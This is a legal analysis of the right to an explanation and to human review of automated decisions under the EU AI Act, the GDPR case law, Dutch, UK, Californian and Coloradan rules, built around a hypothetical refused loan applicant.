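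The Act comes closest to such a duty in its rules on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, unless the law treats this as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum cases. The log must identify who checked the match, but it need not include why they thought the faces matched.

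A related rule applies to police who search recorded footage for a face. They may not rely solely on the system's output to make a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone, so they need some other ground. They must document each use of the system in the police file, and they usually need authorisation from a court or an independent authority. Police who request authorisation will presumably have to give reasons for the search, but the Act does not mention a record of the other ground on which they later act.

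Under the Act, a supplier that considers its system exempt from high-risk classification under Article 6(3) must document why. Suppliers of high-risk systems must have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff for matters such as testing, data and risk. Banks and employers that only use high-risk systems have neither duty.

A supplier could still create the missing duty through its instructions, which the bank must follow. These must describe the oversight measures that the supplier expects the bank to carry out. If the supplier instructed officers to write down the reasons for each refusal, a bank that ignored this would arguably breach Article 26. The bank could reply that Article 26(3) leaves it free to organise its own staff and activities when it implements those measures. Suppliers may also be reluctant to include such an instruction because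 it would make their products slower to use.

Other laws may require a record where the AI Act does not. The Act leaves the bank's other legal duties in place, and it expressly allows countries to give workers stronger protection when employers use AI.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 comes closest to covering the officer's reasoning. It lets the applicant ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation of the tool's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The European Parliament added this right to the European Commission's original proposal during the negotiations. The 2026 amendments did not change it; the Commission's *Article 86*, an online copy of the text as of 27 July 2026, marks no change.

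The Act does not define "main elements". One could read the phrase narrowly, as the main inputs behind the score. The bank would then tell the applicant that her recent defaults and low income had raised her estimated risk, but would not have to mention the payslips or the 40% rule.

Hospes and colleagues read it more broadly, to include the main reasons for the decision, the data behind it, how much each factor counted and the likely effects on the person. Parliament's draft had referred to the "main parameters" and the "related input data". They argue that "elements" is broader than the more technical-sounding "parameters". The removal of "input data" weighs against them, but they reply that people cannot exercise their rights without knowing which data an organisation used. They acknowledge that at least one scholar, Hacker, doubts whether the right generally covers the influence of each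 input.

The wording supports the broader view in one important respect, because the "decision taken" is the bank's, not the tool's. If the officer refused the loan because the applicant's repayments would exceed the bank's 40% limit, that calculation was a main element of the decision, and a list of the tool's inputs would leave it out.

Explaining the tool's "role" in the procedure may also require explaining what the officer did. Hospes and colleagues read this as requiring the bank to explain how far the tool determined the result, how much room the officer had to depart from it, and whether he used that room in this case. To establish the last point, the bank would have to ask the officer or consult a record of his reasoning that no article required him to make.

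Even on this reading, the bank does not need to have had good reasons for its decision. If the officer saw the flag and stopped reading, the bank could accurately explain that the flag was the main element of the decision.

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) shows how such an admission could still be useful. BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, argues that an explanation must help people identify breaches of the Act and complain about them. The bank would have to disclose the tool's purpose, the specific data it used and how it reached the result. The explanation should also let the applicant see whether human oversight was effective. She could then complain about an officer's failure to open the file.

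BEUC, which campaigned for the right to an explanation, also wants organisations to explain decisions without being asked, and to give reasons within a short deadline if they think no explanation is due. Article 86 requires neither. It also sets no deadline or fee for answering a request, so Hospes and colleagues suggest borrowing the one-month limit from data protection law. No court had interpreted the article when they wrote, but a first request for a ruling, Case C-806/24, had reached the EU's Court of Justice in November 2024.

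### When the right does not apply

Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output. A recital narrows this to decisions based "mainly" on the output. Hospes and colleagues think the article takes precedence over the recital, so the output must matter to the decision but need not be its main basis. They add that a decision can qualify even if a person took it.

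If the officer did his calculation before he saw the flag, and the flag changed nothing, the bank can argue that it did not decide on the basis of the output and so owes no explanation under Article 86. Oddly, a stronger independent justification therefore weakens the applicant's right to hear it. A bank that merely claimed to have ignored the flag could make the same argument, and without a record of the officer's reasoning the applicant would find it hard to tell whether the claim was true.

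The refusal must also have a legal or similarly significant effect on her, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Parliament's draft also included harm to "socio-economic well-being", but the final text leaves this out. Commentators disagree whether a purely financial loss is enough. Hospes and colleagues think a serious one can be, and point out that the test refers to what the affected person considers harmful.

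If the bank buys finished scores from a credit agency instead of running its own tool, the agency is the deployer because it uses the system, but the bank takes the final decision. Hospes and colleagues think the applicant can probably demand her explanation from the agency. But the agency has not seen her payslips and does not know what the officer did with the score, so it could explain only the score.

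Finally, Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. The main such right is the right to information about automated decisions under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. BEUC says that Article 86 does not apply if the GDPR's right to an explanation does, although it also calls the two laws complementary. Hospes and colleagues would let the applicant use both, because the GDPR does not expressly require an account of the system's role in the procedure. They concede that under Parliament's draft the new right would have applied regardless of the GDPR, and that the final text replaced this with what sounds like the opposite rule. On either view, Article 86 matters most when the officer takes a real part in the decision, because the GDPR right mainly covers automated decisions.

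### Whether the duties apply yet

The amendments kept the AI Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 but postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 12 to 14, 18, 19, 26 and 27. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Before the amendments, it was due to apply from the same date as the duties on credit tools, so its position in the Act made no difference. Its position now matters, and the result can be read in two ways.

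On one reading, the Article 86 right has applied since 2 August 2026, because Article 113 lists the parts of the Act that start on other dates and Article 86 is not among them. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case, supports the general point that the postponement is limited to Chapter III and does not cover other obligations relevant to high-risk systems. It gives the transparency rules as its example and does not mention Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* also treats August 2026 as the start date for every provision without its own date.

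The other reading depends on the term "high-risk AI system". Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk and which are exempt, is in the part of Chapter III that does not apply until December 2027. One can argue that until then no system is legally high-risk, so Article 86 does not cover any. The bank might also be unable to explain the tool properly, because its supplier does not yet have to provide the information that Article 13 requires.

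Article 111(2), the rule for older systems, strengthens the second reading. If a high-risk system reached the market before the relevant part of Chapter III starts to apply, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers such as the bank, only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Every credit tool in use today reached the market before December 2027, so on the literal wording the bank does not yet have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86.

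The second reading fits the text better, because the exemption covers "this Regulation", not just the design rules. A supporter of the first reading could reply that the second leaves the August 2026 date for Article 86 without any effect. They could add that the exemption makes sense as a way to spare suppliers from redesigning old products, and the bank can explain a refusal without redesigning anything. The question remains open, so a cautious bank might still answer the applicant to avoid a dispute.

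The exemption has no end date for private companies. If the bank keeps its present tool and the design does not change significantly, it can go on using it after December 2027 without most of the duties in the table. Only suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed significantly. Because the Act defines "placing on the market" as the first time a system becomes available in the EU, a bank that bought the same unchanged tool in 2029 could also claim the exemption.

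Much would then depend on what counts as a significant change, since suppliers may retrain a credit model as new repayment data come in. The Act's closest defined term is "substantial modification", a change that the supplier did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. This definition fits older tools badly because their suppliers may never have done such an assessment.

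### Guidelines and standards

The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on Article 6 by 2 February 2026, with examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's timeline, updated after the amendments, still lists them as due. It also lists forthcoming guidance on risk management, quality management and monitoring after sale, but none on Article 86. In January, BEUC had asked for guidelines on that article.

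Standards will affect what logs contain and how oversight is designed. A standard could specify a field in which a reviewer gives reasons for accepting or overriding an output. A supplier that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a technical standard drawn up at the EU's request, is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. White & Case reported in July 2026 that many of the technical standards, guidelines and assessment procedures were still in development, and the EU gave this as one reason for the delay. Until the standards are final, suppliers have to judge for themselves how detailed a log should be.

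### Fines and complaints

Article 99(4) lists the breaches for which a company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the cap is the lower of the two amounts. The list includes the supplier's main duties and all of Article 26, but not the impact assessment in Article 27 or the right to an explanation in Article 86.

Those two articles can still be enforced, because Article 99(1) requires each country to set penalties for any infringement of the Act by an operator. An employer that deletes its logs too early risks a fine up to the maximum set in the Act, while one that refuses to explain a decision faces whatever penalty its own country has chosen. A bank that fails to tell an applicant that it uses a high-risk system breaches Article 26 and risks the larger fine.

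She can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. The authority must take her complaint into account when supervising the market, but she has no right under the article to a ruling on her loan. The Act also gives her no claim for compensation. Hospes and colleagues think courts might allow one under national law, at least in Austria, but regard the question as unsettled. Consumer organisations can also bring collective actions over breaches of the Act.

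### What falls outside the Act's main duties

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the supplier defines in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A general assistant is therefore not high-risk merely because someone could use it to assess a loan, so most everyday use of assistants, such as summarising a report or drafting a letter, is outside the rules on logging, oversight and explanation.

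The Act applies less clearly to the officer who asks an assistant for a credit memo. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that the system falls within Annex III. A bank that set up an assistant to assess every loan application could therefore take on a provider's duties, including the duty to build in logging. It is less clear that one officer would change the system's intended purpose by pasting a single file into a chat window. If he did not, the memo with the false claim about "irregular income" could determine the outcome, and the Act would not require a log or a notice, or give the applicant a right to an explanation.

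The AI literacy duty in Article 4 does cover general assistants, and it already applies. AI literacy means the knowledge that staff need to use AI sensibly. White & Case explain that organisations originally had to ensure a sufficient level of it, but since the amendments they need only take measures to support its development. A training course on automation bias might meet this duty, even if no one who attended it ever wrote down the reasons for a decision.

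The high-risk rules do not cover AI used for business strategy, because Annex III does not list that use. A consultancy that relies on an assistant when it advises a client to close a factory owes nobody an explanation under Article 86, even if many people lose their jobs. If the client then used an AI tool to choose which workers to dismiss first, that tool would be high-risk. The workers could ask about the tool's role in selecting them, but not about the assistant's role in the decision to close the factory.

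## European data protection rulings and guidance on explaining decisions

The refused loan applicant may also have a right to an explanation under the GDPR. This right depends on whether the decision was automated, regardless of whether the bank's tool is high-risk under the AI Act or when the Act's postponed parts start to apply. Under the case law of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), who signed the refusal does not determine whether the decision was automated.

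### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71 gives the example of automatic refusal of an online credit application. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the CJEU read this right as a prohibition, which binds an organisation even if nobody invokes it.

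The prohibition does not apply if automating the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. This intervention comes after the automated decision, so an officer who reviews a refusal because the applicant complained provides a safeguard, but the original refusal still counts as automated.

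Article 15(1)(h) lets the applicant ask whether the bank made such a decision about her. If it did, she can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's significance and likely consequences for her. Articles 13 and 14 require the bank to provide the same information without being asked. Under the GDPR, these duties apply "at least" to decisions covered by Article 22. An applicant could argue that they sometimes go further, but her claim is much stronger if Article 22 applies.

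### A score that counts as a decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders estimates of how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for an explanation, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It cited trade secrecy and would not say which factors it had used or how much each one counted. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to act, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

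The CJEU held that a credit score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA had produced the score by profiling, and it affected OQ significantly because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

The judges therefore asked whether SCHUFA had calculated the score automatically, not whether anyone at the bank had taken part in refusing the loan. Because they treated the score as the decision, the conduct of the bank's staff mattered only as evidence of how much the bank relied on the score.

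The judges were worried about a loophole. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could withhold the logic of the score on the ground that it had decided nothing. The bank might owe OQ an explanation, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so she would get the information from neither of them.

As a result, SCHUFA's scoring is prohibited where lenders draw strongly on it, unless an exception applies. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided an exception, because the law regulated the use of scores and not their calculation. However, the German provision comes close to requiring reliance reasons, because anyone who uses a score to decide on a contract must be able to show, under a scientifically recognised statistical method, that the data behind the score are relevant to the prediction.

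Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the CJEU's first interpretation of Article 22. The limits of the ruling are still unclear, including how minor a refusal can be and still fall under the article. MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach GDPR* (2025) summarises Case C-568/25, in which an Austrian consumer association is suing an online shop that automatically refuses to let some customers pay later or by instalments because of their credit rating. An Austrian court has asked the CJEU whether Article 22 covers such refusals.

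### When a reviewer only adopts the output

The bank in the loan case runs the tool itself, so it both produces the flag and refuses the loan. The broad meaning of "decision" does not depend on who does the calculation, though the bank could say that the CJEU's argument about a loophole does not apply because it concerned three parties rather than two. If an officer could take a case outside Article 22 by clicking "refuse" after every flag, the applicant would lose her right to information about the tool's logic, just as OQ would have.

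Others have also applied the ruling beyond credit agencies. On the day of the judgment, the Hamburg data protection authority compared AI systems that prepare decisions with credit agencies, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* applies the "draws strongly" test to an expert who signs a report that software helped to produce, and concludes that the signature proves very little.

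Article 22 may therefore still apply to the loan refusal, because the officer saw the flag at 10.14 and refused the loan at 10.16 without opening the bank statements. The CJEU has not yet ruled on a reviewer like him, and it did not say how much reliance counts as "strong".

The share of flagged applicants who are refused does not show whether the flag decides the refusals. Suppose the tool flags 195 applicants at each of two banks, and the officers at each bank refuse 185 of them, or 95%. At the first bank, 180 of the flagged applicants exceed the 40% limit on repayments. The officers refuse all 180, and also 5 of the 15 who are within the limit. At the second bank, only 60 exceed the limit. The officers refuse those 60, and also 125 of the 135 who are within it. The first bank would have refused nearly all of the same applicants without the tool, whereas the flag appears to decide most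 of the second bank's refusals.

A regulator can tell the two banks apart only if it can see each applicant's repayments as well as the flag. Even then, it cannot tell whether an officer at the first bank did the calculation himself. Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they process data lawfully. A bank that says its officers made the decisions, rather than its tool, would arguably need evidence of what the officers did. The GDPR does not prescribe a record of their reasoning, but it gives the bank a stronger motive to keep one than the AI Act does.

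In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), imposed the largest recent penalty, fining Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decisions and for telling drivers too little about profiling (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, writes that software deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 without any human review. Biçer (2026), in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*, dates the events to 2020–2022 and reports Uber's reply that people now take part in these decisions. Uber has appealed.

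The Uber case does not show how much human involvement would have been enough, because there was none. *Automated Decision-Making*, a National Law Review commentary on the fine, says that nominal review or routine approval is unlikely to be enough. It advises companies to check whether the reviewer has enough information and the authority and ability to depart from the output.

Article 22 could also apply when a loan officer pastes an applicant's file into a general-purpose AI assistant and asks for a credit memo. The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems may not apply to that use, but it is still profiling under the GDPR. If the officer follows the memo's recommendation to refuse the loan without checking anything, the applicant can argue that the assistant's output was the decision.

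### What an organisation must explain

The second ruling concerned a customer in Austria, whom the court calls CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract for €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet (D&B). D&B told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score indicating that her credit standing was very good.

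An Austrian court held in 2019 that D&B had to tell CK more or properly justify its refusal. D&B provided nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had already done enough. CK sued again. The court in Vienna appointed an expert, who said that D&B should disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said D&B should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

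In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of an automated decision. The organisation must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data concisely and in a way that is easy to understand. The person must be able to see which of their data the organisation used and how it reached the result. The organisation has this duty even if its system is complicated.

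Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself, because an ordinary person could not follow it. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed with different data.

The phrase "actually applied" is important because the GDPR requires an explanation to match the assessment that was carried out, and D&B's account did not. CK's disclosed score was very good, but the assessment used by the phone company had found her not creditworthy. If the Vienna court confirmed this difference, D&B would have to explain the assessment it had carried out.

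CK might still be unable to tell whether an explanation was faithful. She had asked for enough information to verify it, but the expert's list of scores would have included other people's data, which the CJEU did not give her a right to see herself. A company that thinks the information would reveal such data must pass it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see.

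The right also gives people little information about whether a refusal was justified. The judges wanted people to understand the reasons for a decision so that they could contest it, but the duty the judges described concerns the calculation and its result. If D&B had scored CK down because of her age, it could have explained the decision correctly by telling her so. She could then have complained about discrimination, which she could hardly do while the company told her only that it had weighed everything equally. But D&B's explanation would not have had to justify refusing someone of her age a €10 contract.

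If the officer calculates that the applicant's repayments come to 42.5% of her income, and the flag plays no part in the decision, neither Article 22 nor the right in *Dun & Bradstreet* applies. The applicant keeps her general right of access to her personal data, but it does not entitle her to be told the officer's calculation. Her right to an explanation is weakest when the bank has the best reasons to offer for its decision, as is also the case under Article 86 of the AI Act.

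### Trade secrets

D&B had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that a country may not settle the conflict between access and secrecy in advance. The company must give the allegedly secret information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests in each case and may order full or partial disclosure.

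Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, has since applied this to SCHUFA. Four people had asked SCHUFA to explain their scores, and an appeal court in Dresden had ruled at least partly in their favour. On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice overturned those rulings and sent the cases back. SCHUFA won its appeals, but *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court's reasons were much less favourable to it. If a score determined whether a bank or shop would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. It cannot refuse simply by calling its method a trade secret.

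The Dresden court must now examine each score to see whether it had that effect. This is hard for a consumer to prove, because she does not know what happened inside the bank. According to Rijo, the judges named six other appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. They also doubted whether the right covers SCHUFA's "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. A person could therefore receive a full explanation of the scores that lenders used but no explanation of the base score, the most prominent score in her own letter.

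In the loan case, the bank uses the tool and would owe the explanation, but the supplier keeps the method secret. The bank would have to get the information from the supplier, perhaps under a clause in the purchase contract, before it could give it to a court. Without it, the bank would risk breaching the GDPR with every automated refusal.

### The Dutch regulator's guidance

The Dutch data protection authority (AP) has published drafts on human review and explanation. In March 2025 it consulted on its draft guidance on meaningful human intervention, and it summarised the responses that June. The draft says that a person's involvement must be more than symbolic, and warns that time pressure or an unclear interface can affect the outcome. An organisation that gives an officer two minutes per file would struggle to meet that standard, even if the officer is senior.

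The Dutch data protection authority followed with draft guidelines on the right to an explanation of automated decisions in April 2026. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that organisations would owe two kinds of explanation. Before the decision, usually when someone applies, they would describe the general process, the types of data used and how much each factor usually counts. When a person asks about a decision about her, they would tell her which of her data they used, how much each factor counted, any intermediate scores, and how these led to the result. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, adds that organisations normally have one month to answer such a request, or up to three if it is complex.

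The AP also wants explanations in plain language. It rejects a letter that tells the applicant she scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1", and prefers one that says the amount she asked for had the greatest effect on the refusal. Following an Amsterdam court ruling, it tells organisations to avoid words such as "may" and "possibly", which leave people unsure what happened.

That preferred letter still does not include the amount the bank would have lent. A comparative explanation would, because it describes how the data would have to change to produce a different result. These changes are easy to work out under the bank's 40% rule. If the new loan's repayments were €200 a month instead of €250, the applicant's total repayments would be €800, exactly 40% of her income, so the bank could tell her that a loan of about €8,000 on the same terms would have met the rule. If the decision rested on a score,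 the bank would have to use the model to find out which changes would alter the result.

Comparisons can also reveal a bad reason. The draft mentions a man in Finland who asked why a lender had automatically rejected him and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman, or if his first language had been Swedish. A statement that "personal characteristics" had affected his score might have been true, but it would not have shown him what was wrong.

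The AP is more cautious about these techniques than the CJEU, which thought it might be enough to tell CK how different data would have changed the result. The draft cites a study that found no available technique explained a decision completely enough for the person affected to check it, so the AP says organisations may have to add further information. It thinks no technique yet sufficiently explains automated decisions made with the most opaque models, and it expects organisations to work out, before using such a model, whether they can meet their duties.

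The AP does not accept a language model's account of itself as an explanation either. In the AP's example, described by PPC Land, a model is asked for the square root of 9, answers 3 and explains that 3 times 3 is 9. This supports the answer but does not describe how the model produced it. Similarly, if the officer asks his assistant why it recommended refusal, the reply that the applicant's income is irregular does not explain how the assistant reached its recommendation, even if her payslips confirm the claim.

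On trade secrets, the draft largely follows the CJEU. An organisation may limit an explanation to protect a real secret or to stop people from gaming the system, but it must still explain as much as it can and tell the person why it has left something out. The consultation closed on 26 May 2026, and the AP said it would use the responses to revise the text. The draft is one national regulator's reading of the GDPR and does not bind courts.

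In a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents that the AP published in April 2026, nearly two in five did not know that they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision. The figure does not show how many know that they can ask for an explanation, but it suggests that the general explanation, which organisations must give without being asked, could matter more in practice than the detailed one, which people have to request.

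### The Bulgarian cases on the AI Act

Case C-806/24 is the first request for a CJEU ruling on Article 86 of the AI Act. Yettel Bulgaria sued a customer over unpaid phone bills, and he objected that an automated system had calculated the charges. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists 17 questions from the court in Sofia. They include whether Article 86 entitles the customer to know which algorithm produced the bills, whether a judge can demand the source code, and whether the customer can be made to pay part of the legal costs if the company explained its calculation only after suing him.

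The case is a poor test of Article 86 because billing for phone services is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses and the article did not apply when the dispute arose. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, predicted a judgment by mid-2026. In late May, Smith (2026) still treated the case as undecided in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* and thought the arguments based on the article could not yet succeed.

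A second reference from the same court, Case C-245/25, bears more directly on the reviewer's problem. An expert witness in a dispute between two insurers used software to help produce his report, adapted its settings and checked the results against his professional knowledge. The referring court asks whether this check satisfies the right to an explanation or whether the expert must account for all the calculations. EU Law Radar lists the case as pending and doubts that the software is high-risk, because the AI Act's entry on courts covers systems used by judicial authorities or on their behalf. If the CJEU does rule on the question, it could clarify whether someone who understands the subject but not the software can properly vouch for its output.

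### The United Kingdom and the proposed EU reform

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which allow organisations to automate significant decisions much more freely. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. An organisation that automates a significant decision must give the person information about it, let her comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks.

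The UK Act also defines solely automated decisions, which the EU text does not. A decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. This test focuses on the officer's part in the decision, whereas the CJEU in SCHUFA focused on the role of the score. The results may often be the same, since an officer who refuses every flagged applicant without reading the file is hardly involved in a meaningful way. UK courts may take the CJEU's two rulings into account but are not bound by them, because both were made after 2020.

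Under the ICO's guidance on AI and data protection, written for the earlier version of the law, a reviewer should weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. By that standard, neither a head office that sees only the flag nor an officer who cannot override it is meaningfully involved.

The European Commission proposed changes to the EU's Article 22 in November 2025, separately from the AI Act amendments that became law in July 2026. Its draft would replace the general right with a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also let an organisation treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. PPC Land reports that the Dutch government warned that some of the data protection amendments went beyond simplification and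 threatened basic principles. The existing Article 22 was still law in August 2026, when the National Law Review commented on the Uber fine. If the proposal passed in that form, the bank could more easily defend letting its tool refuse loans without an officer, but it would then struggle to deny that it owed the applicant an explanation of how the tool reached its result.

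## United States rules on human review and stated reasons

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions, so what an organisation must explain depends on the state and the type of decision. The rule closest to independent justification is Senate Bill 947, a California law on discipline and dismissal. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027.

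### Corroboration before a dismissal

SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, covers automated decision systems (ADS), meaning software whose scores, classifications or recommendations assist or replace human judgement and materially affect people. An employer may not "rely solely on an ADS" to discipline or dismiss someone (enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). If it relies "primarily" on the output, it must "direct a human to corroborate the decision". That person can use "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" or other relevant information, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. The output may not be used for the decision if the employer cannot corroborate it or if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

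According to a commentary in the National Law Review (2026), the law bars output that a reviewer cannot "independently verify or corroborate". Of these terms, the statute contains only "corroborate". The difference matters because a reviewer may corroborate an output with the same data that produced it.

Suppose the bank in the loan case is in California and its productivity tool flags the credit officer for dismissal because he completes fewer files than his colleagues. His manager opens the tool's data, counts the files and gets the same number. She has arguably corroborated the output without looking at any new evidence. Her check could still catch an error, for instance if the tool had counted his holiday as idle time. But if he completes few files because the bank gives him the hardest ones, she will have to look at his work or ask a colleague to find that out. The law allows her to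 do this but does not require it. If she treats her count as a second piece of evidence against him, she is counting the same evidence twice, like the officer who did so with the letter about missed payments.

The bill was stricter in June 2026, when it still required an "independent investigation", according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's legislative analysis, *SB 947* (2026).

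The final wording is also unclear about what the manager has to corroborate, because one clause refers to the decision and the next to the output. An officer can be in the slowest 5% without that being a good reason to dismiss him. If the manager must corroborate the decision itself, she arguably has to show why his low count justifies dismissal. However, California employers can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason, so a court may hesitate to find a duty to justify dismissals in a law about software.

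The law does not define "primarily", as the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out, but two of the employer's duties depend on it. An employer that treated the output as one factor among several does not have to corroborate it or send the employee the written notice, which states that the employer relied primarily on an ADS and that a human corroborated the output.

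In a case against an employer, once someone has shown that the employer used an ADS, it must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the output or that it complied with the law. SB 947 has no rule on keeping records, but an employer with no record of the review would struggle to prove either point. This burden of proof applies when an employer used an ADS for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", whereas the main duties concern discipline and termination. The difference may be a drafting slip, but an employer could use it to argue that it does not have to prove anything after an ordinary dismissal.

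The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that an earlier version would have let workers sue for damages and obtain a copy of their last 12 months of data. The final version gives them only a description of the data, on request. Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports his complaint that it would have required businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" to give notice.

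### California's privacy regulations

SB 947 leaves in place California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which apply from 1 January 2027. These cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care, but only if the technology substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that it does not do so if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

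An officer who refuses a loan two minutes after seeing a flag, without opening the bank statements, fails this test because he has analysed nothing beyond the flag. The regulations would treat his refusal as automated. If he does the repayment calculation and has authority to approve the loan, the regulations do not cover his decision. The GDPR has much the same effect, because the applicant also loses her right to an explanation when the officer has reviewed her application properly.

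If the regulations apply, the business must tell people beforehand how the technology works, what part a human plays and how the business would make the decision if they opted out. They can later ask how the technology processed their information and how the business used the output. The business must also offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, although some hiring and admissions tools are exempt from this requirement.

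Many organisations fall outside the regulations. Zweifel-Keegan puts the revenue threshold at roughly $28 million a year, though a smaller business can be covered because of the amount of personal data it handles or sells. The bank could also argue that the regulations do not apply to its customers' information, because California's privacy statute exempts personal information that a federal financial privacy law already covers.

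### When an output counts in Colorado

Colorado's law also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has no general exception for decisions that a person reviews, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026). The law covers organisations of any size, including nonprofits, and applies to decisions in areas that include lending, jobs, housing, insurance and public benefits.

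Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the test is whether an output "materially influences" the decision. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people.

This test is hard to apply when an officer has both a flag and a good reason of his own. In the earlier example of two banks, the first refused 185 of its 195 flagged applicants, and 180 of those 185 exceeded the 40% limit on repayments. If its officers calculated repayments each time, the flag changed the result for only the other five. On a strict reading, the bank owes Colorado's disclosures to those five.

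Colorado's draft rules of October 2026 instead presumed that an output had influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the output and the decision matched it, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). The bank would then owe disclosures to all 185 applicants unless it could rebut the presumption. A note that the officer did the sum before he looked at the flag would help the bank do so, but a system log showing a flag followed by a refusal would not.

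*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects to the presumption and asks Colorado to narrow it to the statutory standard. *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026), which covers the rules as adopted, says that an output may materially influence a decision if the person responsible reviews it. The adopted rules therefore still cover many cases in which that person would have decided the same way without the tool.

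The law also covers some uses of general assistants that the EU AI Act probably does not cover. The law excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise or draft information for human review. A neutral summary of the loan file would be excluded, but a credit memo that recommended refusal probably would not be, because the law expressly lists recommendations as an output.

### What a refused applicant receives in Colorado

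A bank must give notice before it uses a covered tool, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the tool materially influences a refusal, the bank has 30 days to send the applicant a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it. The bank must also tell the applicant how to find out more and use their rights.

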